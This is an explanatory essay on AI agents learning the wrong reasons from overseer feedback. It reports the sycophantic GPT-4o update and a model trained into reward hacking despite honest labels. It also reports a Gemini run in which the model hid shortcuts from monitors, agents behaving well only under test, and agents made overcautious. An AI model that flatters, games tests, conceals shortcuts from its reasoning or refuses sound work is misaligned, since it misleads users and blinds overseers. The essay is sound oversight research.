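Reading the overseer's reactions more accurately doesn't stop an agent from learning the wrong reason. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, trained small language models every night on the tasks that their simulated users seemed to have approved that day. A separate model chose those tasks by reading the users' reactions. In a customer-service simulation, the customers saw the conversation but not the database that showed whether the agent had done its job. The separate model read their reactions correctly,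 yet in 80 per cent of the tasks it selected, the agent had failed and the customer had thanked it anyway.

Failures among the training examples seem to hurt an agent's performance a lot. Across 97 two-week runs of an online shopping simulation in which users knew the result, Kongsilp found a rank correlation of −0.81 between the share of failures among the examples and the agent's final performance. In one experiment, a version of the separate model mistook polite users who were giving up for satisfied ones, and three of the five agents that relied on it collapsed. These agents had at most 1.7 billion parameters, so a few bad examples might do less harm to larger models.

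### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, noticeably more *sycophantic*. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. These clicks are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that the new signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also says that the company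 focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI did not report how much of the increase in sycophancy came from the clicks alone.

Users could see the whole answer but not its consequences. Someone who reads that quitting a job on impulse is brave may click thumbs-up but a month later regret having quit. This is close to Lang and colleagues' model, if we treat the later consequences as the part the overseer can't see. Other users may simply have enjoyed the flattery. In that case the agent learned the real reason for their clicks, but they wouldn't want it to act on that reason.

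OpenAI's tests before the release didn't catch the problem. The model did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But the measures in that trial included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so a model that had learned to please people could score well. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It released the model because of the users' response, and later called that decision wrong.

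It would have been easy to test whether a model had learned to help users or to please them. For example, a tester could show the model a poor business plan, presented once as the user's own and once as a stranger's. A model that has learned to be helpful should find the same faults both times, while one that has learned to please will find fewer in the user's plan.

### Crediting approval to what the overseer believed

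If the agent knows what the overseer thought had happened, it can treat her approval as evidence about that rather than about what actually happened. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) illustrates this with a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. People judging it from a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. An agent that knows they thought they saw a grasp can learn to grasp the ball rather than to hold its hand in front of it.

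The model in *When Your AIs Deceive You* requires a probability for every possible course of events, which no real person works out. Lang and Forré use a list of features instead. Each feature has a worth to the overseer, an actual strength in the behaviour, and a strength that she believes it has. What the behaviour is worth to her depends on the actual strengths, while her feedback depends on the strengths she believes in:

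- value = Σ (actual strength × worth)
- feedback = Σ (believed strength × worth)

The difference matters in the case of the overseer who never opens attachments. Suppose she grades messages on two features, private data leaving the firm (D) and useful content (U).

| Message to an outsider | Features she believes it has | Her grade | Features it has | Its value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary update | U | +1 | U | +1 |
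| Client data in the text | D and U | −2 | D and U | −2 |
| Client data in an unopened attachment | U | +1 | D and U | −2 |

The first two grades show that U is worth 1 and D is worth −3. An agent that takes her grades at face value concludes that it can send client data as long as it uses attachments. An agent that knows she didn't open the attachment can apply the −3 to the third message and predict that she would object if she opened it.

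This works only if her beliefs vary enough. If she had never seen private data leave the firm, D would not have affected any of her grades, and the agent could not work out what D was worth to her. Lang and Forré prove that the feedback determines the value of every behaviour if the combinations of features she has believed were present linearly span all those that can occur.

Even a perfect model of her beliefs may leave the answer open. In the example with the two programs, the log looks the same after a successful installation whether or not the agent had added the command to hide errors. Suppose she thinks both are equally likely. Her feedback then reveals only the average value of the two, so they could be worth 4 each, or 104 with the command and −96 without it. An agent that adopts the second pair of values will always add the command. Lang and colleagues prove that, in general, a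 total reward function fits all her feedback if it has the form

G + G′ + *c*,

where *c* is a constant and G′ is a total that some reward function could produce and that averages to zero under her beliefs, whatever she sees.

The researchers tested the remedy in four simulated settings where ordinary RLHF failed to find the best behaviour. When the agent had the correct model of the evaluator's beliefs, it found the best behaviour in three of them. The researchers attribute one of these successes to luck, because the feedback had left several reward functions possible.

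A developer also has to find out what the person giving feedback believes. Lang and Forré suggest using large pretrained models for this. The model of her beliefs wouldn't have to be exact, as long as it could represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows. Their paper is theoretical, so this proposal still needs testing. In the firm, a simple first step would be to record which attachments she opens. But an agent that wrongly assumes she overlooked something will disregard a verdict that she meant. If she opened the attachment and approved because the recipient was the firm's lawyer, the assistant should learn from her approval.

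### When training reinforces the wrong part of the behaviour

An overseer may judge only an agent's answer, while the training also reinforces the reasoning that came before it. Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, showed that this can make a model cheat more even if every answer it learns from is honest. They worked with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini:

1. They gave the model programming problems with several tests, one of which was wrong. To pass them all, the model had to write code that treated the wrong test as a special case.
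2. They told it to pass the tests even if it had to do this. It did so 28 per cent of the time.
3. They sampled repeatedly, kept only honest solutions and checked them with a language model and by hand. This left 146 examples.
4. They removed the instruction from the prompts and trained the model on the honest solutions, along with the reasoning that led to them.

On new problems of the same kind, the trained model cheated significantly more often than it had before training. When the training prompts still included the instruction, the model cheated less often, as expected after training on honest solutions.

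Azarbal and colleagues think the reasoning explains the difference. Although the solutions were honest, the model's reasoning included an intention to pass the tests in 32 per cent of cases and a remark that a test was wrong in 20 per cent. This reasoning responds to the user's request when the instruction is in the prompt, but training without the instruction teaches the model to think about passing the tests when nobody has mentioned it. The assistant could learn something similar if it wrote "a client's tax number would settle this, but I'll leave it out" before each draft. The overseer would approve of the drafts, and training on the whole text would teach the assistant to keep considering the tax number.

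They also trained other OpenAI models on the same examples. GPT-4o cheated more afterwards. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which already cheated often, cheated less, so the honest answers had some effect too. But every model cheated more than it did after training with the instruction left in, so the effect probably doesn't come only from a hidden quirk of GPT-4o-mini's writing that other models would not pick up.

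The evidence that the reasoning is responsible is less direct. Readers of *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* suggested training on the answers alone, or on rewritten reasoning, and Azarbal agreed that both experiments would be valuable. Another reader noted that training could make a model write this kind of reasoning more often without strengthening the process that actually produced its answers. The researchers tested only these programming problems and a multiple-choice version of them. They say this effect is almost certainly not why the leading models of the time cheated.

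Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning instead of its solutions. A shortcut here is a way to earn the reward without doing the task properly. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, language about shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent, while features typical of shortcuts became 26 per cent more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

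Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and that the 26 per cent increase means it took 126 over the same number of tasks at the end. It mentioned 89 of them in its reasoning at the start and 80 at the end, so the number it left out rose from 11 to 46. A developer who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving.

In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the drop, though the comparison covers only two runs. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the incident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The developers objected to the shortcuts, but the model learned to stop mentioning them in its reasoning, which made the shortcuts harder to detect.

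### A test with separating cases

A developer can look for a wrong reason by running the agent on separating cases. The procedure adapts the test for an overseer's stated reason and has five steps.

1. List the features that vary with approval. Include those that nobody meant to reward, such as length, agreement with the user, whether the overseer can see the result, and what the agent writes in its reasoning. If there is a record of approvals, the methods for finding preferences in feedback data can suggest more.
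2. Build separating cases for these features, using minimal pairs where possible.
3. Write down what each rival reason predicts before running the agent.
4. Run the agent several times on each case, and run a copy without the training or memory in question on the same cases. Liang and colleagues used tasks where the right action was the same with and without the notes, so they could attribute any increase in harmful actions to the notes. Score what the agent does, not how it explains itself.
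5. Choose a repair that fits the error, and test the repaired agent on new cases.

The developer can test the assistant with the same three messages that would identify the overseer's rule. The table shows what the assistant would do under four of the seven rules.

| Test message | Rule P | Rule E | Rule L | Rule PE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long newsletter to outsiders, no client data | send | withhold | withhold | send |
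| Long internal memo with client data | withhold | send | withhold | send |
| Short outside note with client data | withhold | withhold | send | withhold |

If the assistant withholds the newsletter and the memo but sends the note, it has learned to judge by length. If it withholds all three, it isn't following any rule on the list and may have become too cautious.

Other wrong reasons need different cases.

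| What the agent may have learned | Test | Sign of the wrong reason | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| To go by a feature that accompanied the right one | Present each feature without the other | Its actions follow the irrelevant feature | Add these cases to the training data, with the overseer's verdicts |
| To look good to the overseer | Give it the same task when she can see the result and when she can't | It does worse work when she can't see | Show her the result, or stop learning from verdicts on results she can't see |
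| To please the user | Present the same work as the user's and as a stranger's | It judges the user's work more kindly | Give users' approval less weight, and add verdicts from people who know how good the work is |
| To hide its shortcuts | Count shortcuts in its solutions and mentions of them in its reasoning | Mentions fall but shortcuts don't | Apply the penalty to the solutions only |

Showing the overseer everything may take too many resources. Lang and colleagues mention combining a few verdicts based on full information with many that are easier to collect because they rely on partial information. They also suggest letting her question the agent about what she can't see, although she would then need some way to check its answers.

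When the reasoning is the problem, a developer can leave the training prompts unchanged or filter out examples whose reasoning dwells on cheating. Azarbal has also worked on using the same technique in reverse. The model produces answers under instructions that discourage bad behaviour, then trains on those answers paired with more permissive instructions, so that it learns to behave well even when the prompt leaves room to misbehave.

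Correcting one error in an agent can cause the opposite error. Liang and colleagues had users complain that uncritical feedback had hurt them in the past, and let the agents take notes. With these notes, Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in about 60 per cent of sound arguments, up from about 1 per cent. A developer who has trained a model to flatter less should therefore test it on good work as well as bad. Similarly, once the assistant has learned to withhold the short note, it should still send the long newsletter.

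### What the test cannot show

The test distinguishes only between reasons the developer thought of. If the only client data in the test messages is nine-digit tax numbers, an assistant that withholds any message with a nine-digit number from outsiders will pass, but it will later send a client's medical history to a stranger. Varying the kind of data would expose this mistake, though the developer has to suspect it first. Like the overseer's verdicts, a test of behaviour cannot separate reasons that always lead to the same action.

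Rare mistakes may also not show up in a limited number of runs. If an agent makes no mistakes in *n* independent runs, the upper limit of a 95 per cent confidence interval for its error rate is about 3/*n*. After 100 runs without a leak, the assistant might still leak data in 3 per cent of similar cases, and this estimate doesn't apply to cases of a different kind.

An agent that can recognise a test may behave well only during tests. The overseer can compare its work when she can and can't see the result, but this is informative only if the agent believes the result is hidden when it is. She may be able to tell from the agent's written reasoning whether it suspects a test, but an agent that has learned to leave things out of its reasoning might not mention the suspicion.

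Finally, whoever scores the test has to know what the agent did. If the overseer scores it herself and still doesn't open attachments, an assistant that leaks client data through them will get full marks.
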